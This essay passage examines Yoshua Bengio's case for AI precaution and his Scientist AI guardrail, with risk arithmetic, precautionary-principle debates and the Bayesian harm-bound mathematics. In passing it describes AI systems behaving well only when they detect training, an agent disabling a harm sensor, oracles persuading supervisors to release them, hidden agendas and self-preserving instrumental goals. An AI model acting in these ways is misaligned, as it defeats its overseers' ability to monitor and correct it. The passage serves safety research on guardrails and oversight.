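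Bengio has given fewer figures for the risk than Hinton has. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes his 2023 estimate of around a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". His 2024 essay instead cites a survey of other researchers, whose median estimate was 5%. In October 2025 he predicted major risks within five to ten years and said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of destroying democracy, was "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In 2026 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people don't really know whether the probability is 0.1%, 1% or 90%.

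The FAQ contains something more useful than a single figure, a way for readers to work out their own. Bengio asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change. $P_A$ is the chance that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, $P_B$ is the chance that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic aim, and $P_C$ is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences then prevent the catastrophe. The risk is roughly

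$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction occurs, assuming the two are independent. A worried reader who chose 50%, 50%, 40% and 60% would get a risk of 14%, while a relaxed reader who chose 10%, 10%, 10% and 95% would get about 0.1%.

Bengio says to average the final products. The average of these two readers' results is about 7%, but averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 3.2%, less than half as much. The difference arises because the worried reader gives high answers to all the questions, and she multiplies those answers together. A person who gives a moderate answer to each question because experts are divided on it can therefore understate the risk that the same experts' views imply.

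### What a scientist may claim and what a minister should do

In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking "all the necessary precautions".

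Bengio tells this story in his August 2023 essay to illustrate a point he takes from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher. Caution requires scientists to avoid claims they can't support, but it requires decision-makers to take precautions even when they are unsure.

The two men could have agreed completely about the evidence. A 10% chance is much too low for a physicist to announce a discovery, because the physicist's worst mistake would be to publish something false. But a government at war should not ignore a 10% chance, since its worst mistake would be to let an enemy build the bomb first.

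Keeping the scientist's role separate from the policymaker's also stops caution from being added twice. If a scientist believes the risk is 10% but reports 30% to be on the safe side, and a minister then adds her own safety margin, the policy will be far more cautious than either intended. The scientist should report 10% and leave the margin to the minister. Bengio doesn't always find it easy to stay in one role. When he says that a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, he is making a value judgement, on which a computer scientist has no more authority than anyone else.

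Before the Trinity test of the atomic bomb in 1945, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated, correctly, that the fire would not sustain itself. The FAQ nevertheless presents the decision to go ahead as an example of people taking a grave risk under uncertainty. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence, and that is a better argument for precaution than the test itself.

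Bengio applies the scientist's half of the rule to pessimists too. His argument for precaution doesn't require the companies' current safety methods to fail. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that they will.

### Which precautionary principle

Bengio writes in his 2024 essay that rational decision-making under such uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle". Several principles go by that name, and they require very different things.

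The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still delay a measure by arguing that it isn't cost-effective, and judging that requires some idea of how likely the harm is and how much the measure would reduce it.

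In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes more demanding versions of the principle. These put the burden of proof on whoever creates the potential risk, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one version that would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism".

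Bengio has used both kinds of argument. In October 2023, he argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio 2023) that the experts' disagreement signals great uncertainty and that, with so much at stake, this uncertainty justifies more research. Two months later he went much further and asked the senators to treat a potentially dangerous system as "unsafe until proven safe". Its developer should have to demonstrate its safety before fully training it, he said, as a pharmaceutical company must for a new drug.

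Ignorance is a better argument for the research than for placing the burden of proof on developers. Research is comparatively inexpensive, and it reduces the ignorance. The drug rule works because a company can test a new medicine on a few thousand volunteers. A developer can't run a comparable trial of a superintelligence, because the system could take over the world during the test. If the standard is proof, no developer could meet it at present, so the rule amounts to a ban. In his detailed wording, Bengio asks only for "appropriate scientific evidence" that a system is "sufficiently safe". But a regulator would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which brings back the probability estimates that the principle was supposed to avoid.

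Still, the comparison with drugs reflects how people outside the industry think. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but that hardly anyone would accept such odds when boarding a plane, taking a medicine or living near a nuclear plant.

In a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner tried to work out when it is reasonable to guard against the worst case. The rule for doing so, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is absurd as a general rule for living, since the worst outcome of crossing the road is death, so Gardiner restricted it with conditions borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call the paper seminal.

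Under these conditions, decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable. Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic outcomes. Hopster notes that other philosophers of precaution set a similar limit, which Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement".

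AI fits some of these conditions well. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictive laws by arguing that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for policy, but here their argument supports precaution, because the rule applies only where probabilities are unreliable. The condition that people care little about the potential gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about what superintelligence could add to her life, but someone with a fatal disease might care about nothing else. And Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether an AI takeover is realistic.

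Sunstein's main objection is that there are risks on every side. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Stopping AI could mean that people die of diseases it would have cured, or give a lead to a hostile government that doesn't stop. It could also require surveillance on a scale that endangers freedom, a risk Bengio takes seriously. The sceptic in his FAQ imagines a government that monitors every keyboard to make sure nobody builds a dangerous AI. Bengio replies that protecting democracy is necessary for reducing existential risk, because authoritarian rulers lack the checks that catch catastrophic mistakes. If the strong principle forbids any activity that could plausibly end in disaster, it may forbid banning AI as well as building it.

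Sunstein has since made an exception for catastrophes. In his book *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin appealing for extremely bad outcomes when science can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an essay on unknown probabilities, still treats the question as open and describes his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help". A politician who follows Bengio from uncertainty to precaution therefore relies on a step that one of the precautionary principle's best-known critics finds reasonable in some cases, but that nobody has fully worked out.

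### When a precaution pays

The test for Anna's ban, whether the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost, also shows how much ignorance Bengio's argument can tolerate. With $p$ and $L$ again standing for the probability and size of the catastrophe, a precaution that costs $c$ and removes a share $r$ of the risk pays when $prL > c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}.$$

Suppose $c$ is 5 and $L$ is 1,000, in the same unit. If the precaution works perfectly, $r$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5%. People who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 50% should then all take the precaution, so they don't need to agree on the probability. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, $r$ is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 5%. The person at 1% should then refuse it and the person at 50% should accept it, so they need to settle their disagreement about the probability.

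| Probability of catastrophe | Average net gain if the precaution removes all the risk | Average net gain if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −4 | −4.9 |
| 1% | 5 | −4 |
| 5% | 45 | 0 |
| 20% | 195 | 15 |
| 50% | 495 | 45 |
| 90% | 895 | 85 |

The 0.1% that Bengio mentioned on the podcast is below the threshold even for the perfect precaution. He can therefore leave most of the range open, but he needs to either rule out the lowest figures or give the higher ones some weight. Giving 0.1%, 1% and 90% equal weight yields an average of about 30%, which is more than enough to justify precaution, but anyone who assigns those weights is no longer claiming ignorance.

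$r$ matters much more than the public debate suggests. Bengio told Time in 2023 that he couldn't bring the risks to zero, but that if people could reduce them "by a factor of 10, well, let's do it". That reduction makes $r$ equal to 0.9 and the threshold 0.56%, only slightly higher than for the perfect precaution. Bengio is more optimistic in the FAQ, where he writes that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by almost as much.

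This is right if the danger comes from one malicious or careless person among many. If 10,000 people have access and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5%, compared with about 0.01% for ten people. But if the usual training methods give nearly every such system dangerous goals, allowing only ten careful laboratories to have access barely reduces the risk. How well a precaution works therefore depends on where the danger comes from, which Bengio's premises don't establish.

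The formula can also account for Sunstein's point that there are risks on every side. If the precaution has a 0.4% chance of causing a different catastrophe of the same size, such as a permanent dictatorship, that adds 4 to its cost. The threshold then rises from 0.5% to 0.9% for the perfect precaution, and from 5% to 9% for the weak one.

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it rejects the weak precaution. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, the worst outcome is that people pay for it and the catastrophe happens anyway, a loss of 1,005. Without the measure, the worst loss is 1,000. Maximin would reject a measure that removed 99% of the risk for the same reason. Since Bengio accepts that nothing brings the risk to zero, he can't be relying on maximin in its simple form.

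A modified rule does better by comparing average losses at the highest probability that anyone can reasonably defend. At 90%, the average loss is 900 without the weak precaution and 815 with it, so the rule favors the precaution. But this lets the most pessimistic person who counts as reasonable decide the policy, and people end up arguing about who counts as reasonable instead of about the probability.

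Bengio's reasoning is strongest when a measure is cheap or removes much of the risk. Funding safety research and requiring companies to report what they are building are probably cheap enough. To justify an expensive measure that other countries might ignore, he needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, not just the claim that nobody knows how large it is.

### The charge of Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite and living that way requires giving up little. The standard objection is that this reasoning justifies anything. For example, it would be rational to give your wallet to a stranger who promised infinite happiness in return, however unlikely his story. Critics accuse people who worry about AI of making the same mistake, by multiplying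 a tiny probability of the world ending by the enormous harm that would result.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He adds that the loss needn't be infinite, because plenty of finite disasters on the way to superintelligence would be bad enough.

The survey is weaker evidence than he makes it sound. The think tank AI Impacts ran it, and 2,778 researchers took part, according to IT Brew (2024). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was invited but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of the questions took the doomers' perspective, and that some required respondents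 to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

People who worry about extinction may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, but there is a limit to how much this can explain. About 14% of those invited took part. If half of them put the risk at 5% or more, then about 7% of everyone invited did. Even on the absurd assumption that everyone else invited would have answered zero, the average would be at least 0.35%. That is below the threshold for the perfect precaution in the example above, but far higher than the probability that a stranger can grant infinite happiness.

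Bengio trusts the survey about as much as he trusts economists' long-term forecasts, and says such figures can't be the only basis for policy. Unlike Pascal's case, his can change with evidence. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, the probability of catastrophe would fall and his argument would weaken. No discovery would similarly weaken the argument for accepting the stranger's promise, because he can always double the reward.

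The size of the stakes can still distort the argument. In Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a sceptic divides risk into the hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of that value. He observes that the value here seems to be all human life until the sun burns out, which is so large that the other two factors hardly matter. He also complains that "AI" is far too vague a hazard. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on the distant future, since the lives of people now alive are enough to support it. His four-part poll also partly specifies the hazard and how well defences might hold, but readers have to supply the probabilities, and they will mostly be guessing.

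Tiny numbers can also enter through $r$. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the danger, joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical research on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, and a reduction of that size would justify a great deal of mathematical work. But if the true reduction were one in a hundred million, the same calculation would still give about 80 lives, and no experiment could tell the two cases apart. An argument that starts from a substantial risk can therefore still resemble Pascal's if nobody can say whether the remedy has any effect.

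### What delay costs

People who want faster progress point out that caution also harms people. Bengio agrees that advanced AI could bring immense benefits in health and prosperity. But he replies that a bet to double life expectancy quickly, at the risk that everybody dies or loses their freedom, would not be "worth much", and that it would be better to find the cure for cancer a bit later.

That is too hasty if a person cares only about how many years she herself will live. A forty-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 40 years left. If life expectancy doubled to 160, she would have 120. To maximise her expected years, she should accept the bet even at a 60% risk of immediate death, because a 40% chance of 120 years gives her 48 expected years, more than the 40 she has now.

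Bengio's reply works because of the word "later", since the choice is between superintelligence now and superintelligence after more work. If five more years of work would make it safe, a 40-year-old who waits risks only dying within those five years, a chance of about 1%. Out of self-interest, she should wait if the risk of going ahead now is higher than that. By the same reasoning, an 85-year-old with an even chance of surviving five years should go ahead at any risk below 50%. Delay therefore harms some people, mostly the old or ill, and Bengio doesn't say much about them.

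Bengio's case for delay looks stronger for society as a whole. If a year's delay led to ten million deaths because cures arrived later, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points to break even, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A ten-year delay at the same rate would have to lower it by 1.25 points, or a quarter of a 5% risk. A pause in which nobody did any safety research would probably not achieve that. Bengio proposes both slowing down and investing heavily in methods of control.

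Bengio adds that many of the people who argue for speed are very rich or work for companies that profit from it. Their interests may explain why the argument is so popular, but they don't refute it. His stronger point is that an AI company that risks extinction is in the same position as the fossil fuel companies, which went on taking risks with the climate because they kept the profits while everyone shared the damage.

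The rivalry between the United States and China complicates any delay. Bengio thinks democracies are much better at protecting human rights and is uneasy about China gaining the lead. But he argues that a rogue superintelligence would threaten people in every country, so neither government should want the other to make a mistake. Both therefore have an interest in a treaty, but that doesn't let either check whether the other is complying, and Bengio concedes that software is easy to modify and hide. He places some hope in monitoring advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

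### LeCun's objections

LeCun is a friend of Bengio's and has debated him many times. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* quotes LeCun's view that AI is "an amplifier of human intelligence". An amplifier has no goals of its own, and Bengio accepts that a system without goals could be safe. He is trying to build one. But he points out in the FAQ that it took very little work to turn ChatGPT into Auto-GPT, a program that set itself tasks and carried them out. Safe tools don't remove the danger as long as some people want agents.

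In 2023 LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet was invented, how to make one safe. Bengio used to think the same way. The sceptic in his FAQ makes a similar argument using the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage. He adds that governments can regulate something without knowing its exact form. Rules on biological agents, for example, don't depend on knowing which pathogen will cause harm. Licensing, audits and tests of dangerous capabilities would likewise suit many kinds of AI.

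LeCun's comparison with jets has another weakness. Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes. That method works for AI failures that people survive, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but not for extinction, which would leave no one to investigate. LeCun would presumably say that small failures will come first and that people will learn enough from them. Small failures have come first so far, but whether people learn enough from them depends on how fast capabilities grow between failures, which is why Bengio worries so much about sudden jumps.

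LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire, he says, because they evolved as social animals, and machines didn't. Bengio can grant this, because he is concerned about instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, which a machine could have without any instinct for power. Even if no such goals arose by themselves, someone could program them in. Bengio's case for precaution requires only that domination is possible, which LeCun's argument doesn't rule out by showing that it isn't inevitable.

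LeCun has also suggested that good AI systems would defeat bad ones, since most people are good. Bengio hopes so, but he gives two reasons for doubt. First, an AI system may behave badly even if its owner means well. Second, attack can be easier than defence. For example, a rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it before the defenders had found a cure. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons because the disease could spread to their own side, a risk an AI would not face. This is plausible for biology. In other areas, such as finding and repairing software flaws, defenders with good AI might do better, and neither man can say in general which side would win.

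LeCun suggested in 2023 that people will not build a system if they realise it is unsafe. Bengio answers that people can be greedy or mistaken, and that they may not realise the system is unsafe. The record supports Bengio, since companies have kept building more capable agents while saying openly that they don't know how to control superintelligent ones.

The underlying disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun can fairly object that nobody can prove a negative, and that in science the burden lies on whoever asserts that a danger exists. Fermi would have agreed with him. But a company that builds a superintelligence exposes other people to the consequences, and in medicine and aviation the burden lies on those who expose others to risk. Bengio's position is therefore stronger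 than LeCun's on this point, provided he can show that the danger is realistic. The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 has made that easier than it was when he wrote his essays.

Bengio and LeCun are closer on whether anyone can solve the problem. LeCun regards safety as essentially a solvable engineering problem, according to *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024). In the same month, Bengio compared AI development to driving fast on a mountain road in fog, where there may or may not be a precipice ahead. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his new research pointed to a technical solution and had raised his optimism "by a big margin". He still wanted AI development to slow down until someone had shown that the solution worked.

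## Precaution as a design rule for AI

The technical solution that made Bengio more optimistic is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It would also apply his argument for precaution to individual decisions. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes that the AI should not take an action if any plausible theory of the world predicts that the action would cause major harm. The correct theory is among the plausible ones because it fits the data, so an action is safe if none of them predicts harm.

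Governments can argue indefinitely about which theories are plausible. A machine needs a definition, and Bengio and his collaborators have tried to write one.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI must have intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it) to be a dangerous agent. A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers gave one category twice the weight of another.

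Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only kind of action would be to give probabilities. One part, the world model, would generate theories that could explain the data. The other, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more plausible theories.

Today's language models learn to imitate what people wrote, but Scientist AI would treat that writing as evidence. If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record only that somebody wrote this. It would separately estimate how likely the sentence is to be true, since the author may have been mistaken or lying.

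Bengio and colleagues want to use the system for scientific research and for studying whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. They also want to use it as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. It would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

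They justify the project by the precautionary principle and apply the same caution to its schedule. Because nobody knows when dangerous agents will arrive, they plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails now while developing the full system, which they would train from scratch.

### Bounding an unknown risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out mathematics for such a guardrail. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the member who is right. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the danger, the committee has to adopt the highest estimate any member gives.

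Real theories differ in plausibility, and Bayes' rule measures by how much. In the paper, a theory $\tau$ is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. Each theory starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. In the simplest case, its posterior probability after the observations $D$ is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z\in D} P_\tau(z),$$

where $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability that the theory gave to the observation $z$. Each theory also gives a probability that an action in context $x$ causes harm. Write $h_t(\tau,x)$ for the probability that theory $\tau$ gives after $t$ observations. The aim is to find an upper limit for the harm probability under the true theory $\tau^*$ without knowing which theory that is.

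One of the two main results assumes that the observations $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of the same die. It also assumes that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true one is among them with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the posterior of $\tau^*$ approaches 1, and after some number $N$ of observations $\tau^*$ remains the most probable theory (Proposition 3.1). Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. For every $t \geq N$,

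$$h_t(\tau^*,x) \le h_t(\tilde\tau,x).$$

This is Proposition 3.3. It holds because the product for $\tilde\tau$ is at least as large as the product for $\tau^*$, but the posterior of $\tilde\tau$ is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large. The proposition does not give $N$, so nobody can tell when the protection begins.

An AI agent's actions also change what it observes next, which breaks the comparison with dice. The paper's other main result therefore drops the assumption of independence. It numbers the theories $i^1, i^2, \ldots$ from the highest posterior to the lowest and, with $Z_{1:t}$ standing for the first $t$ observations, keeps those in the set

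$$I^\alpha_{Z_{1:t}}=\Bigl\{i^n : P(i^n\mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i^m\mid Z_{1:t})\Bigr\}.$$

A theory counts if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let $i^*$ be the true theory's index. Proposition 4.5 says that if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every context $x_t$,

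$$h_t(\tau^*,x_t)\le \max_{i\in I^\alpha_{Z_{1:t}}}h_t(\tau_i,x_t).$$

The proof depends on a limit to how badly evidence can mislead. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$ (Proposition 4.2). Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of that posterior to the price of a share that never rises on average. If such a share had more than a one in ten chance of growing tenfold, buying it and selling at that point would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. As long as the true theory's posterior stays above $\alpha$, the theory stays in the set, so the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

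### A patch for a hospital network

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's network, and the guardrail has three theories. The patch may be sound (posterior 0.90), it may clash with older equipment (0.08), or an attacker may have tampered with it (0.02). The probability of serious harm is 0.001 if the patch is sound, 0.05 if it clashes and 0.60 if someone has tampered with it. The average is

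$$0.90\times0.001+0.08\times0.05+0.02\times0.60=0.0169,$$

or about 1.7%. If the hospital accepts risks of up to 2%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the patch. A cautious guardrail that takes the worst theory with a posterior of at least 5% gets an estimate of 5% and blocks it. If the tampering theory counts as well, the estimate jumps to 60%.

| Rule | Theories that count | Estimated harm | Decision at a 2% limit |
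|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.10$ | sound | 0.1% | allow |
| Average | all three, weighted | 1.7% | allow |
| $\alpha=0.05$ | sound, clash | 5% | block |
| $\alpha=0.02$ or lower | all three | 60% | block |
| Largest product (Proposition 3.3) | tampering | 60% | block |

At $\alpha=0.10$, the supposedly cautious rule is less cautious than the average because it ignores both dangerous theories. A low $\alpha$ makes the rule cautious, and how low it must be depends on the guarantee the hospital wants.

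If each theory started with a prior of one third, the guarantee holds with just under 85% confidence at $\alpha=0.05$. For 90% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.033, which still leaves the estimate at 5%. For 99%, it must be below 0.0033, which brings in the tampering theory and raises the estimate to 60%. A weaker bound in the paper (Proposition 4.3), which divides the largest product by $\delta P(i^*)$, gives 36% at 90% confidence and a useless 360% at 99%.

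In practice nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so developers have to assume a lower limit for it. Bengio's argument to governments has the same gap, since it needs a lower limit for the probability of catastrophe. The limit for the prior would also be very low, because Scientist AI would favour simple theories, halving the prior for each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory 20 bits long would have a prior of about one in a million, and a 99% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ of about one in a hundred million. At that level, some very strange theories could block an action.

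Blocking the patch is also risky, because the guardrail gives a 90% probability that the patch is sound, and the hospital may be open to attack without it. This is Sunstein's point about risks on every side. The 2024 formula doesn't account for the risk of blocking, but LawZero's 2026 design partly does, by comparing the risk of answering with the risk of withholding the answer. For the hospital, that comparison could favour a patch with a 1.7% risk if leaving the network alone carried a 3% risk.

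Evidence can also relax the rule. Suppose technicians run the patch on an isolated copy of the network and nothing goes wrong. This result has a probability of 10% if someone has tampered with the patch and 90% otherwise, so the posterior probability of tampering falls from 2% to about 0.2%. With $\alpha=0.003$, which is low enough for the 99% guarantee, the rule no longer counts the tampering theory, and the estimate falls from 60% to 5%. The patch remains blocked, but the hospital now knows it should test the older equipment next.

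### The guardrail in a test

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambler with ten slot machines. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the average payouts, so there were at most 1,024 theories, and each play gave evidence about the string. The gambler preferred machines that seemed to pay well, but if a payout exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers designed this conflict to resemble the one a company faces when its profits conflict with safety.

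Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost every play, so the gambler rarely died and won little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few plays, and the gambler died often. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, though it sometimes led to both less reward and more deaths.

That last result weakens the practical case for the cautious rule. A hospital could also have blocked the patch by keeping the average and lowering its limit from 2% to 1%. The cautious rule adds a guarantee, but even that was weak for large $\alpha$. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, the rule usually underestimated it.

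Limiting the risk of each action also does little to limit the total risk over a long series of actions. The researchers point out that a gambler who takes a 10% risk of death on each of 25 plays has a 93% chance of dying. At 2% a play, the chance is still 40%. An AI agent that takes a million actions would need a limit of about one in a hundred million per action to keep the total risk near 1%.

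### Theories that the system misses

Unlike the gambler's guardrail, a guardrail for the real world could not consider every possible theory, which the authors list as one of their open problems. They expect to train neural networks to approximate the posterior, but say that finding the relevant theories is much harder.

Some errors in the approximation are more dangerous than others. If the network wrongly treats a bad theory as plausible, the guardrail may block something harmless. Bengio worries much more about the network missing a plausible theory. If the hospital's guardrail leaves out tampering, its average falls to 0.5%, and no choice of $\alpha$ restores the missing theory. Training doesn't easily reveal the gap, because the network rarely generates theories to which it wrongly assigns a low probability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for plausible theories to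 a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

Bengio's remedy is to make the system consider every theory in the scientific literature and to search deliberately beyond the ones it already favours. It would then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would help a great deal with familiar dangers such as poisons and software faults, but less with a superintelligence, which is dangerous partly because it could find something people haven't thought of.

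Defining harm creates a further difficulty. Suppose a system learns about harm from a sensor. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same data until the sensor fails or somebody tampers with it, so the system cannot tell from earlier data which is true. An agent might then disable the sensor. The cautious rule offers some protection, because with a low enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt.

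### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, on 3 June 2025 to build the system. LawZero (2025) said it had more than 15 researchers and that its legal form would protect it from market and government pressure. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported initial funding of $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars.

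In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to Bengio's organization LawZero, according to LawZero (2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. LawZero needs computing power because its full design does not start from an existing language model, which would bring human drives with it. Bengio's hedged warning therefore persuaded at least two governments to pay for a remedy, though funding research is much easier for them than restricting an industry.

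One study that LawZero lists tested whether language models can detect interference with their own workings. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added noise to them, while it processed one sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence perfectly, and could learn to distinguish the two kinds of interference, one of which developers use in training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training and behave well only then. The study doesn't show that any model does this, but the possibility is a reason not to rely only on observing a system's behavior.

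### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

AI safety researchers have long discussed question-answering systems, which they call oracles. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle were surprisingly good at persuading their supervisors to release them.

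An oracle might be able to influence events without lying. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. If it says the bank is sound, that may come true as well. Since both answers would be accurate, a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They also wanted it to keep no memory between questions, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

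They also argued from simplicity that a theory containing a hidden agenda starts out less probable because it takes more bits to write down. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. This is reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about theories that have to describe agents anyway, and a good theory of the world has to describe many people with agendas.

LawZero gave a fuller answer in July 2026, when *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case. The paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may reward a predictor for fitting a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its predictions. They also must not choose between two versions by checking which did better in the world, because that could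 favour a version that makes the world easier to predict.

The paper then considers all the predictors that training might produce. It groups them into bands with similar scores on the training objective and derives the bound

$$\nu_t\{Q: Q\text{ is dangerous}\}\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the predictor $Q$ is dangerous after $t$ steps of training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share a thousandfold, the risk is one in a million.

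Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. If a plot needed 30 false reassurances, and a predictor had a one-in-ten chance of giving each by accident, the chance of all 30 would be $10^{-30}$. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and a hidden goal would make them occur together. Their argument therefore depends on whether training can produce such a goal without rewarding it. They argue that nothing in training favors such a goal, which is plausible, but they assume the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than prove it. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

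Their bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, agents built around the predictor, or several predictors working together. It also measures danger by what the available data imply, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. Their proposal specifies what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but not yet how to build it. The safety case is a serious argument for a design, and its assumptions are explicit enough for others to test, but it is not evidence that a working Scientist AI would be safe. MIRI, which doubts technical fixes, could accept the theorem and still reject the assumptions.

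### Competition from agents

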